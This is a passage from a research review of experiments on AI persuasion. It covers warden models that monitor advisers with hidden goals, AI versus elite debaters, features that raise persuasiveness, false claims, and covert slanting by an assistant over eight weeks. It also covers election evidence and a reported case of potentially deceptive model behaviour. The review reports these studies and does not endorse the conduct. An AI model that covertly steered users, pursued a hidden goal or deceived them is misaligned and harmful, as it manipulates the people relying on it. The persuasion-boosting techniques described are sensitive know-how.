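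These results suggest that thinking about a chatbot's motives makes people more careful, but learning that it is a machine does not. The protection may not last, though. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to such notices, and users could start to ignore a warning that appears before every conversation.

Knowing a chatbot's motive did not protect shoppers much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers told participants that a chatbot would promote some products, and labeled those products "Sponsored". Of these participants, 55.5% still chose a sponsored product, only 5.7 points fewer than without the notice and labels, and that difference could be chance. When the researchers instead told the model to hide its sales pitch, the share fell to 40.7%. Together with the eight-week experiment, this suggests that a persuader loses much of its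 power when it hides its purpose.

### Noticing persuasion and resisting it

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions knew what it was trying to do and still moved 6.3 points. This need not mean that they failed to defend themselves, since a juror who knows that a lawyer is arguing for a client may still find the lawyer's evidence convincing. A good defence would help people reject bad arguments while still accepting good ones. Most of these tests can't show whether a defence does this, because they measure only how far people moved, and a warning that made people ignore every argument would get a perfect score.

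Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, which is somewhat reassuring. But they did not test whether people who had seen the warning would still listen to an AI that gave them accurate information.

Inoculation is meant to build this judgment in advance by showing people weakened examples of manipulation. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes using it for AI. It cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which protection extended to arguments the training had not covered, and a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about manipulation to around 5.4 million YouTube users. Neither study tested resistance to chatbots.

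*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a way to make people harder for AI to persuade, in which they played the part of a language model in training. AI persuaders later succeeded significantly less often with these participants than with a control group. The trained participants rated the AI as, if anything, slightly more persuasive, so they may have become better at resisting it without thinking it less skilled.

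The closest test of LeCun's filter gives people a second AI, called a warden, that watches the conversation and sends them private advice. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made four decisions with an AI adviser. In two of them, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate or invest in a fund with high fees. It succeeded 65.4% of the time when participants were on their own and 30.4% when they had a warden. The warden was a weaker model than the adviser, so a filter may not need to be as smart as the attacker, as LeCun assumed. The warden helped least with hiring, where the improvement could be due to chance.

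The study also included honest advisers, and with them the warden made participants choose correctly 8.6 percentage points less often, partly because it treated ordinary investment advice as possible manipulation. If all mistakes are equally harmful, these figures mean that a warden does more good than harm only when at least about 20% of conversations are manipulative. If a successful manipulation is ten times as harmful as wrongly ignoring a piece of good advice, the threshold drops to about 2.4%. A warden therefore makes more sense for a minister's major decisions than for everyday shopping.

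Participants gave the warden an average of 3.9 out of 5 for trust after just four conversations. The warden could protect them only because they took its advice, and a dishonest warden would benefit from the same trust.

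## How persuasive AI is in experiments, and why

Sceptics such as Simon and Tadepalli accept that chatbots argue well in experiments. Some of those experiments set AI against strong human opponents, and others tested what makes one AI more persuasive than another.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant chatted by text with a partner arguing for one of ten British policies, typically for about 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether the partner was a human or an AI. The AI persuaders were leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to supply plenty of facts.

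The researchers tried hard to find humans who could beat the AI. Before the first experiment, they held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited back roughly the top tenth to compete alongside ordinary workers. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policies themselves, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. Every group except the ordinary workers competed for a top prize of £1,000.

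| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but they moved listeners only about 1 point more than before, which could be chance. They trailed the AI models in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and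 4.1 after. The table shows a smaller gap before coaching because that row pools the AI results from three experiments.

No individual human clearly beat the AI either. The most persuasive person in the first two experiments, a coached debater, moved listeners by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The estimation method pulls unusual scores towards the group's average, so it could hide an exceptionally persuasive person. But when the researchers dropped this adjustment, only 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If the humans had been as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would have been significantly above it by chance.

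The AI also turned 48% of opponents into supporters, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

The 2025 meta-analysis that Linch describes found humans and language models about equally persuasive, but some earlier experiments with live conversations had found AI more persuasive. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, point out that many older experiments used single written messages instead of conversations, and that human persuaders often earned little or nothing for succeeding. Weak incentives would have made the humans look less persuasive than they were, so they can't explain why AI did no better than humans overall. Weaker models and the lack of conversation probably explain that result.

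Work on campaign advertising supports this explanation. A 2025 study of Claude 3.5 found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. When Chen and colleagues tested newer models in a similar setting, the chatbots were more persuasive. Besides their lead on immigration, they raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The advertisement figure is less certain because the minimum-wage video failed to play, so the researchers estimated its effect by adjusting a result from the older study. The chatbots also had more time to persuade, since the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds and a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words.

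### Saying more in the same time

AI's lead over the debaters may come mostly from how much it writes. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In one part of the second experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made the AI wait about 92 seconds and limited its replies to about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a plausible range from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 points ahead.

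The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and both ratings fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their sense that it understood them fell by only 7 points, and they found it more human. They stayed in the conversation just as long, so boredom does not explain the result. But the researchers changed speed and length together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

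The number of claims can't fully explain the differences in persuasiveness. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they made four or five after coaching. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The full-speed AI made 37, which is a similar proportional increase to that from four or five to 12, but it was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed AI. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive than the slowed AI's, perhaps because the debaters chose better ones.

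Typing also put the humans at a disadvantage that speech would reduce. At an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, a debater could say nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not start typing while waiting for a reply. These restrictions kept AI-written text out of the human messages but slowed the humans further. A spoken debate might therefore be much closer. But political campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, so an advantage confined to text would still matter.

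### What raises an AI's persuasiveness

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied the causes directly in three earlier experiments, using 19 models and 707 political issues. They count 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, and the number of individuals was 42,357. The design let them change one feature of the AI at a time and measure what it added:

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
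|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 6.1 points | 2.9 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 9.8 points | 0.6 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.3 points |
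| Information about the listener in advance | 8.5 points | 0.4 points |

The third and fourth rows show the effect of a form of post-training. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind. In later conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations was much less effective, adding only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

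Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that choosing among replies helped a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, the most, raising its effect from about 6 points to 9. This is probably the source of the 51% figure, since an increase of 51% would take the model's starting effect of 5.9 points to 8.9. For the commercial models, the same method added 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8, or about 6%. The 51% figure therefore describes the improvement in a model that was less persuasive to begin with. That improvement still matters for misuse, because it made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

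Developers' ordinary post-training can also make a model much more persuasive. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. By the study's estimate, a model would need more than 100 times as much computing power in training to gain that much from size alone. Researchers outside OpenAI can't see what changed between the versions, so they don't know whether the increase was intended.

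The effect of size is least certain for commercial models, which matter most. Among the open models, which all received the same post-training, larger ones were reliably more persuasive. Among the commercial models, a tenfold increase in size added an estimated 0.3 points, with a plausible range from a 1.2-point loss to a 1.9-point gain. Developers do not publish the sizes of most of these models, so the researchers relied on outside estimates. Chen and colleagues also found differences between companies' models that are hard to attribute to size. Claude models were the most persuasive in both of their experiments, and Grok was the least.

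Personalisation helped much less than public concern about "microtargeting" would suggest. The researchers told the AI the person's starting opinion and reasons, and used age, politics and other details to train models and choose replies. None of these methods added more than 1 point. This may be because any chatbot can adapt once a person starts answering, so advance information adds little. The result is weak evidence about an assistant with years of information about its user, since these models received only a short profile of a stranger.

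Combining the most effective features made the AI considerably more persuasive. In the conversations that the researchers' analysis predicted would be the most persuasive, the effect averaged 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

### Whether facts do the persuading

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think most of these features work by adding information to the conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions they tried, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Instructions to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or begin by listening carefully did worse than instructions to use facts. The moral appeals and careful listening even did worse than just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

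Making more claims might persuade people because each claim adds a little, or because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the individual claims. The experiments do not separate these possibilities. A researcher could do so by giving some people an AI's twelve arguments and others only the one that best fits their stated concerns. If the single argument worked just as well, long lists would persuade mainly because they are more likely to include it.

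Election experiments also suggest that facts matter to AI persuasion. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues tested 12 models in three elections and found that AI could shift voters' preferences. To see how much facts contributed, they stopped some of the models from using them. Chen and colleagues object that this might make a model worse at conversation in general, so a drop in persuasion would not prove that facts were responsible. For example, a chatbot that is not allowed to mention unemployment figures will also struggle to answer a voter who asks about them.

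Chen and colleagues' own experiments are the best reason to doubt that facts always make AI more persuasive. They told newer models to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 study, and found no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. GPT-5 shifted support by about 20 percentage points with the plain instruction, but only 11 with the instruction to use facts. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with facts in their first experiment, though by a smaller margin. Claude and Grok did slightly better with facts.

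To look for a reason, they had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no clear relationship with how much people's views changed. Openly rebutting the listener was associated with less change, and suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with more. GPT-5 suggested actions unusually often under the plain instruction, which may be why it did so well. But an AI may suggest actions mostly to people who already seem convinced, so the suggestions could be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

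These findings are compatible if saying more usually helps, but an instruction to use facts can keep a particular model from doing something it does better. An evaluator who tests a new model with only one set of instructions could therefore badly underestimate how persuasive it is. With GPT-5, testing only the factual instruction would have missed almost half of the effect.

### More claims, and more false ones

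Most of what the AI models said in the 2025 experiments was accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

This trade-off can be large. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and about 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and about 78% were accurate. A listener would therefore hear roughly 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, instead of about 8 and 2. Whether this leaves the listener better informed depends on which claims they remember.

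The evidence mostly suggests that false claims do not persuade better, even though a model can invent whatever suits its case. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, making more inaccurate ones was not associated with greater persuasion. They also told one large model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK institute that worked on the study, suggests that a model trying to say as much as possible may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

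When the researchers trained open models to imitate successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by about 5 percentage points and persuasiveness hardly changed. A developer could therefore make a model more accurate while keeping it persuasive, but listeners are unlikely to demand this. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, how strongly people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that some AI models were more accurate on average than the humans, while others were far less accurate.

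Schoenegger and colleagues tested honest and deceptive persuasion within the same conversations. They gave Americans a ten-question quiz, with a £10 bonus for the most accurate. Some took it alone, and the others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who could also win £10 for being persuasive. For each question, the researchers secretly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that the advice "may or may not be helpful" and that following bad advice could lose them the bonus.

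Claude got people to follow its advice more often than the humans did, whether it was steering them towards right or wrong answers. Its honest advice raised people's scores and earnings, and its deceptive advice lowered them. Some questions were about events in the following two weeks, such as whether New York would get warmer, so people could not look up the answers. Officials are in a similar position when they have to act on a forecast before anyone can check it.

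The quiz also shows that persuasiveness alone does not make an AI harmful. A model that persuades people of correct answers is useful, and Claude's advice was harmful only when the researchers assigned it a wrong answer to argue for. Besides measuring how persuasive a model is, researchers therefore need to test when it will use that ability to deceive.

### From opinions to actions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured behaviour by letting participants share a £1 bonus with Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

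Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable. Most of it came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than agreeing to a monthly payment.

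*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured a slightly more demanding action, signing a real petition. AI models talked with 14,779 British adults for about seven minutes about petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

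In the first experiment, the AI's effect on opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on signing, with a correlation of only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second experiment, instructions to give facts about the issue were among the best for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures, which they raised by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the strategies raised them by 23.7.

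One reason is that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from those who did. Someone who already wants nuclear disarmament doesn't need another argument for it, but may need a reminder that signing takes a minute. An organisation with many passive sympathisers could therefore gain more from an AI that gets them to act than from one that converts opponents.

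Changing opinions and changing behaviour may still be related. With only 15 combinations, even a true correlation of 0.5 could plausibly produce an observed one of 0.05, and random error in each measurement pushes the figure further towards zero. The strategies in the second experiment also had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation to explain. Still, a developer that ranks its models only by how far they change opinions could easily misjudge which is best at getting people to act.

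### How long the effects last

Researchers have followed up on some of these conversations after a month or more:

| Persuader | Effect at once | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in a conversation | 8.8 points | 3.2 points after one month |
| GPT-4o, in a 200-word message | 6.1 points | 3.0 points after one month |
| AI models in the experiments with expert humans | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
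| Human persuaders in the same experiments | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months |

The first two rows come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Conversation was clearly more persuasive than a written message at first, but almost none of that advantage remained a month later. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a lasting advantage of about a point. Even so, someone who wants to influence a vote next month has less reason to prefer a chatbot to a leaflet than the immediate results suggest.

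In the experiments with expert humans, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could still detect a small effect of the AI after 5 to 10 months, but no longer any effect of the human persuaders. The AI's lasting effect makes it less likely that people had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would keep that up for months. But the effect on donations did not last. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

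AI's effects on belief in conspiracy theories seem to last longer than its effects on policy opinions. In the 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the effect of talking with GPT-4 lasted at least two months. This may be because participants got specific answers to the evidence they found convincing, and could remember those answers when the subject came up again. Policy opinions may revert because friends, parties and the news keep repeating the opposing arguments. Nobody has tested this directly by following both kinds of belief with the same model over the same period.

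An AI that talks to someone every week could have a much larger lasting effect than these figures suggest if each conversation adds to what remains of the last, but later conversations could add very little if people get used to its arguments. We can't tell which is right from the follow-ups, because they measured the effect that remained after one conversation on each issue, or at most a few.

### Paid attention and typed words

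As the sceptics point out, most of these experiments paid people for their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, too, the large effect of a single open conversation came from a survey in which researchers assigned people a topic to discuss. Participants do seem to have been interested in the conversations. In the 2025 experiments, they could stop after two exchanges without losing their pay, but they continued for seven on average, although they had already set aside the time before the AI said anything.

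The conversations were also short and in writing, usually between strangers, and nobody argued the other side. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested no experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople. They also note that messages from friends or doctors can be unusually effective, so an AI that beats a debater the listener has never met might still lose to someone the listener trusts. Most of the studies asked people for their opinion within minutes of the conversation, and the actions they measured were small, such as signing a petition or giving away part of £1. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say the results could differ for outcomes such as vote choice, large donations and compliance with public health policy.

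## Whether the effects appear outside experiments

Any political campaign or intelligence agency can now use models like those that beat champion debaters. In November 2026, Tadepalli argued that if AI persuades as well in ordinary life as it does in experiments, the effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli looked for these effects in elections, foreign propaganda and social media, and found no sign of them.

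### AI advertising in the midterms

American campaigns spent at least $187 million promoting AI-generated ads for the November 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times what they spent in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republican groups ran most of the ads, and Republicans lost heavily. Tadepalli says the campaigns acknowledged that the ads had not been very effective.

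The total is a minimum estimate from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. The group finds AI-made ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and looking for AI visuals in the ads it already tracks, according to its earlier release, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). It could easily miss a convincing AI video with no disclaimer and no press coverage. Such videos may be common, since Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. The Republican share is also a little uncertain, because Deck reports it as 90% of the ads and Tadepalli as about 90% of the spending.

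These ads are a weak test of what the experiments measured. Generating a video with AI saves on filming, but viewers still see an ordinary ad that can't answer their objections. Field experiments had already found that campaign contact has almost no average effect on general elections, so AI-made ads would probably have changed few votes even if they were as good as other ads.

AI-made ads may have been worse than human-made ones. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer human-made ads. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports an experiment in which researchers added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos, and voters trusted the labelled videos significantly less.

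*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. His victory alone doesn't show that the deepfakes had no effect, because he might have won by more without them.

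### What the polling error can show

Tadepalli also uses the polls as evidence. If AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, the final polls would have missed part of the change, and the side sending the messages would have outperformed its polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

Other estimates of the polling error are similar. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Democrats were on course to win the national House vote by roughly 13 points, compared with 8.9 in the final polling average. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that Democrats beat their polls by an average of 3.5 points across individual races and the national House vote.

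The most likely cause is that pollsters wrongly guessed which of the people they interviewed would vote, which has nothing to do with persuasion. Morris thinks this explains most of the error. In Morris's September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected margin of 14. The models that relied most on whether people had voted before seem to have done worst. Rothschild suggests that pollsters may also have overcorrected after underestimating Donald Trump in three presidential elections.

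The timing also weakens Tadepalli's inference. The count of AI ad spending had reached $137 million by 21 October, nearly three quarters of the final total. If summer ads changed people's minds, the October polls would have included that change, so it would not have caused any polling error.

The effect could also be too small to detect, because polls have typically missed by about 2.8 points since 1998. If AI ads gained Republicans half a point, Democrats would have beaten their polls by 4 points without the ads instead of 3.5, a difference much smaller than the usual polling error.

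The same reasoning could even support the opposite conclusion. The chatbot campaigns described below supported Democrats or a candidate backed by a Democratic-leaning group, and Democrats beat their polls. Crediting the chatbots with this would be a mistake, and the polls are equally weak evidence that the ads failed.

Morris's data allow a slightly better test. In mid-October, 9% of Trump's 2024 voters who said they would definitely vote were backing Democrats for the House. In a separate survey of people who had voted, the figure was 7%. A late return of Trump voters to the Republicans is the kind of movement Tadepalli was looking for. The difference is within the margin of error, so the polls don't show that the ads worked, but they can't rule out a small effect either.

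### Chatbots that text voters

Campaign chatbots are closer to what the experiments tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who opposes many uses of AI but let chatbots text voters, hoping people would feel listened to. Tadepalli cites figures from the same report showing that in one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbots, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

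Other reports give similar figures, with one exception. Wisconsin Public Radio reports on a chatbot that supported Chris Taylor in a race for the state Supreme Court. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* quotes Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, which runs such chatbots.

| Campaign or company | People or texts | Replies | Reply rate |
|---|---|---|---|
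| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | Not given | Not given | 1.7% |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court race | 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political, by its totals | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8–1.2% |
| Vector Political, by Santalucia's estimate | Not given | Not given | 5–10% |

Vector Political's two rates could both be right if it texts each person several times, because the first is per text and the second is per person. A company that sells chatbots also has a reason to quote the higher number.

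Low reply rates show that people ignore most texts from strangers. To find out whether AI is worse than humans at getting replies, a campaign would have to send similar texts from human volunteers and compare the rates. AI has a clear advantage once people reply. If 10,000 people each want to talk for 15 minutes, human volunteers would need 2,500 hours, while a chatbot could hold all the conversations at once.

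### Foreign influence operations

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations in its first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. Tadepalli takes this to mean that none gained traction with real audiences. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

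This is good evidence that AI doesn't automatically give propagandists an audience. But it is from 2024, and the strongest experimental results involve newer models in live conversations. OpenAI can also only report the operations it catches. An operation that behaved like an ordinary user and won real followers would be harder to catch, though a large one would also have to go unnoticed by social media companies, journalists and rival governments.

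Tadepalli's impression is also that bot accounts are common on social media but don't seem to convince anyone. For example, a group called the Midas Project uncovered a network of hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. But people notice only the accounts that look fake, so this impression leaves out any that pass as human.

### Eight weeks with a covertly biased assistant

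In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. This was easy to notice, but a company that wanted to influence its users could be much subtler. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, for example, a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on universal basic income.

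Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use their chatbot service, which had web search, voice and a phone app. For four weeks, participants did paid tasks with it, such as planning trips, to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided the 3,160 participants into three groups. One group used the covert chatbot for eight weeks, and the other two used an unmodified one. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.

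To illustrate the results, the researchers treated support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote 1 percentage point toward the intended side, with a plausible range of −1.6 to 3.7 points. A single open conversation moved it 21 points, with a range of 17 to 25.

One reason for the difference is that the chatbot had few chances to raise basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's service. By the end, 60% had encountered it, but the chatbot had raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Other political subjects would probably give a chatbot even fewer chances. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the service and immigration in 0.3%. In one week of September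 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

Even among people who received at least one argument because of the covert instruction, attitudes moved only about a fifth as much as in the open conversation. This may be because the covert chatbot usually mentioned the subject only in passing, in about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

### Subtle influence over a longer time

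The experiment gives some evidence against the common worry that tiny nudges add up until they have changed how people think. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for covert arguments received more than twice as many as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. The effect also looked larger among people who had an opening within a day of the final survey than among those who had one within a week, so each nudge may fade before the next one arrives. This comparison is weak, because the researchers made it afterwards and the groups were not random.

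But people whose chatbot favoured basic income averaged only three conversations that mentioned it in eight weeks, and those whose chatbot opposed it averaged fewer than two. An assistant that slanted its answers every day for five years could have a very different effect. The researchers also deliberately kept the instruction mild and did not train the models to be persuasive.

A smaller test in the same study is a better guide to that kind of slant. Before the main experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to present social media favourably to some participants and evenly to others, and paid them all to discuss it. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60% of the change remained three weeks later. The effect was nearly half that of the open conversation about basic income, though the comparison is rough because the topics differ. The researchers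 consider this test closer to open persuasion because they told people what to discuss, although the chatbot did not announce that it was taking a side.

Covert persuasion may therefore be weak mainly when the subject seldom comes up, as was the case for the participants. A minister who uses an assistant to prepare a decision about AI will raise the subject every day, which would give the assistant many more chances to persuade.

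The covert group felt slightly more strongly that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and was slightly less willing to keep using it in future. But they did not use it significantly less during the experiment or trust it less, so a company might not lose many customers at first.

Outsiders have a better chance of catching a biased assistant, because the bias has to appear in its answers. The researchers suggest asking chatbots the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the answers change. An auditor could find a new slant on basic income this way without knowing how the company had introduced it. But the slant would be harder to find if the assistant gave biased answers only to a few officials.

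### The Reddit experiment, fraud and deception

The strongest evidence against Tadepalli's view is the covert University of Zurich experiment on Reddit that Linch describes, in which GPT-4o ranked near the top of the forum's users at changing minds. The other users weren't paid to take part or told they were talking to an AI, so the result avoids two common objections to survey experiments.

The study has serious weaknesses. People go to this forum to have their views challenged, so the AI already had their attention. The researchers did not ask for consent. The accounts' invented personal experiences may have persuaded people who would otherwise have rejected the same arguments. The researchers never formally published the study, so it is hard to check how discussions were chosen and what counted as success. The accounts' rank among users also doesn't show what share of readers changed their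 minds.

Even so, the experiment suggests that AI can be persuasive outside surveys when it has people's attention and can invent a persona they will trust.

Tadepalli's search covers only politics and social media, so it leaves out fraud, which is another test. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated copies of colleagues. We can learn little from this case about AI's skill at arguing, because the criminals used AI to impersonate people the employee trusted. But it shows that averages can mislead. If a fraudster contacts 10,000 people and deceives one, average behaviour hardly changes, but the fraudster may still get $25 million.

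AI systems may also deceive without a human telling them to. In August 2026, Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported "novel and potentially deceptive" behaviours by Anthropic and OpenAI models.

### How reach changes the average effect

Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts a million people and 1.7% of them reply, which is 17,000 people. If 15% of those stay engaged, it has 2,550 real conversations. If each one moves the person's opinion by 10 points, the average shift across the million is:

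0.017 × 0.15 × 10 = 0.0255 points, or about 0.03

Even if the chatbot were twice as persuasive, the shift would be only 0.05 points. Under Santalucia's most optimistic assumptions, in which 10% of people reply and 20% of those stay engaged, it would be 0.2 points. Getting more people to talk to the chatbot therefore matters much more than improving its arguments.

The eight-week experiment gives some idea of how this changes for an assistant that people already use every day. On a scale from 0 to 100, its covert chatbot moved average opinion by about 1.2 points and the open conversation by about 12. Suppose 30% of a population uses one company's assistant, and that these effects would carry over to them:

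| Method | Share of people affected | Average shift among them | Shift across the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts from a campaign chatbot | 0.255% | 10 points | 0.03 points |
| Covert mentions by a daily assistant | 30% | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |
| One open conversation with a daily assistant | 30% | 12 points | 3.6 points |

The last row is the least realistic, because users would notice an assistant arguing with them and could change the subject or switch to another company's assistant. The effect would also fade. But even the covert assistant, which is far less persuasive than the texts with each person it reaches, has about 14 times their total effect.

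Some voters already ask AI for help choosing a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one who was torn over the Los Angeles mayoral race and asked Claude, which recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass. Such requests seem rare, at about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, though a person needs to ask only once before voting.

Campaigns are also trying to influence what assistants tell people. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that urged campaigns to make candidates' positions clearer online, partly because chatbots draw on campaign websites and frequently cite YouTube interviews. A campaign that influenced chatbots' answers could reach people who would never answer its texts. The eight-week experiment did not test this method, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla think biased sources could have larger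 effects than those they measured.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

At the $48 to $75 per persuaded voter that Simon cites, a campaign with $1 million could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters with AI, instead of 10,000 by traditional methods. That would help in a close race, but it would be very hard to detect in a national result. The estimate is also for chatbots, whereas most of the AI spending that researchers have counted in the midterms went to ads.

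The estimate barely applies to the owner of a popular assistant, or to an AI that officials already consult, because neither has to pay much to reach people.

### Weak ability, slow adoption or poor detection

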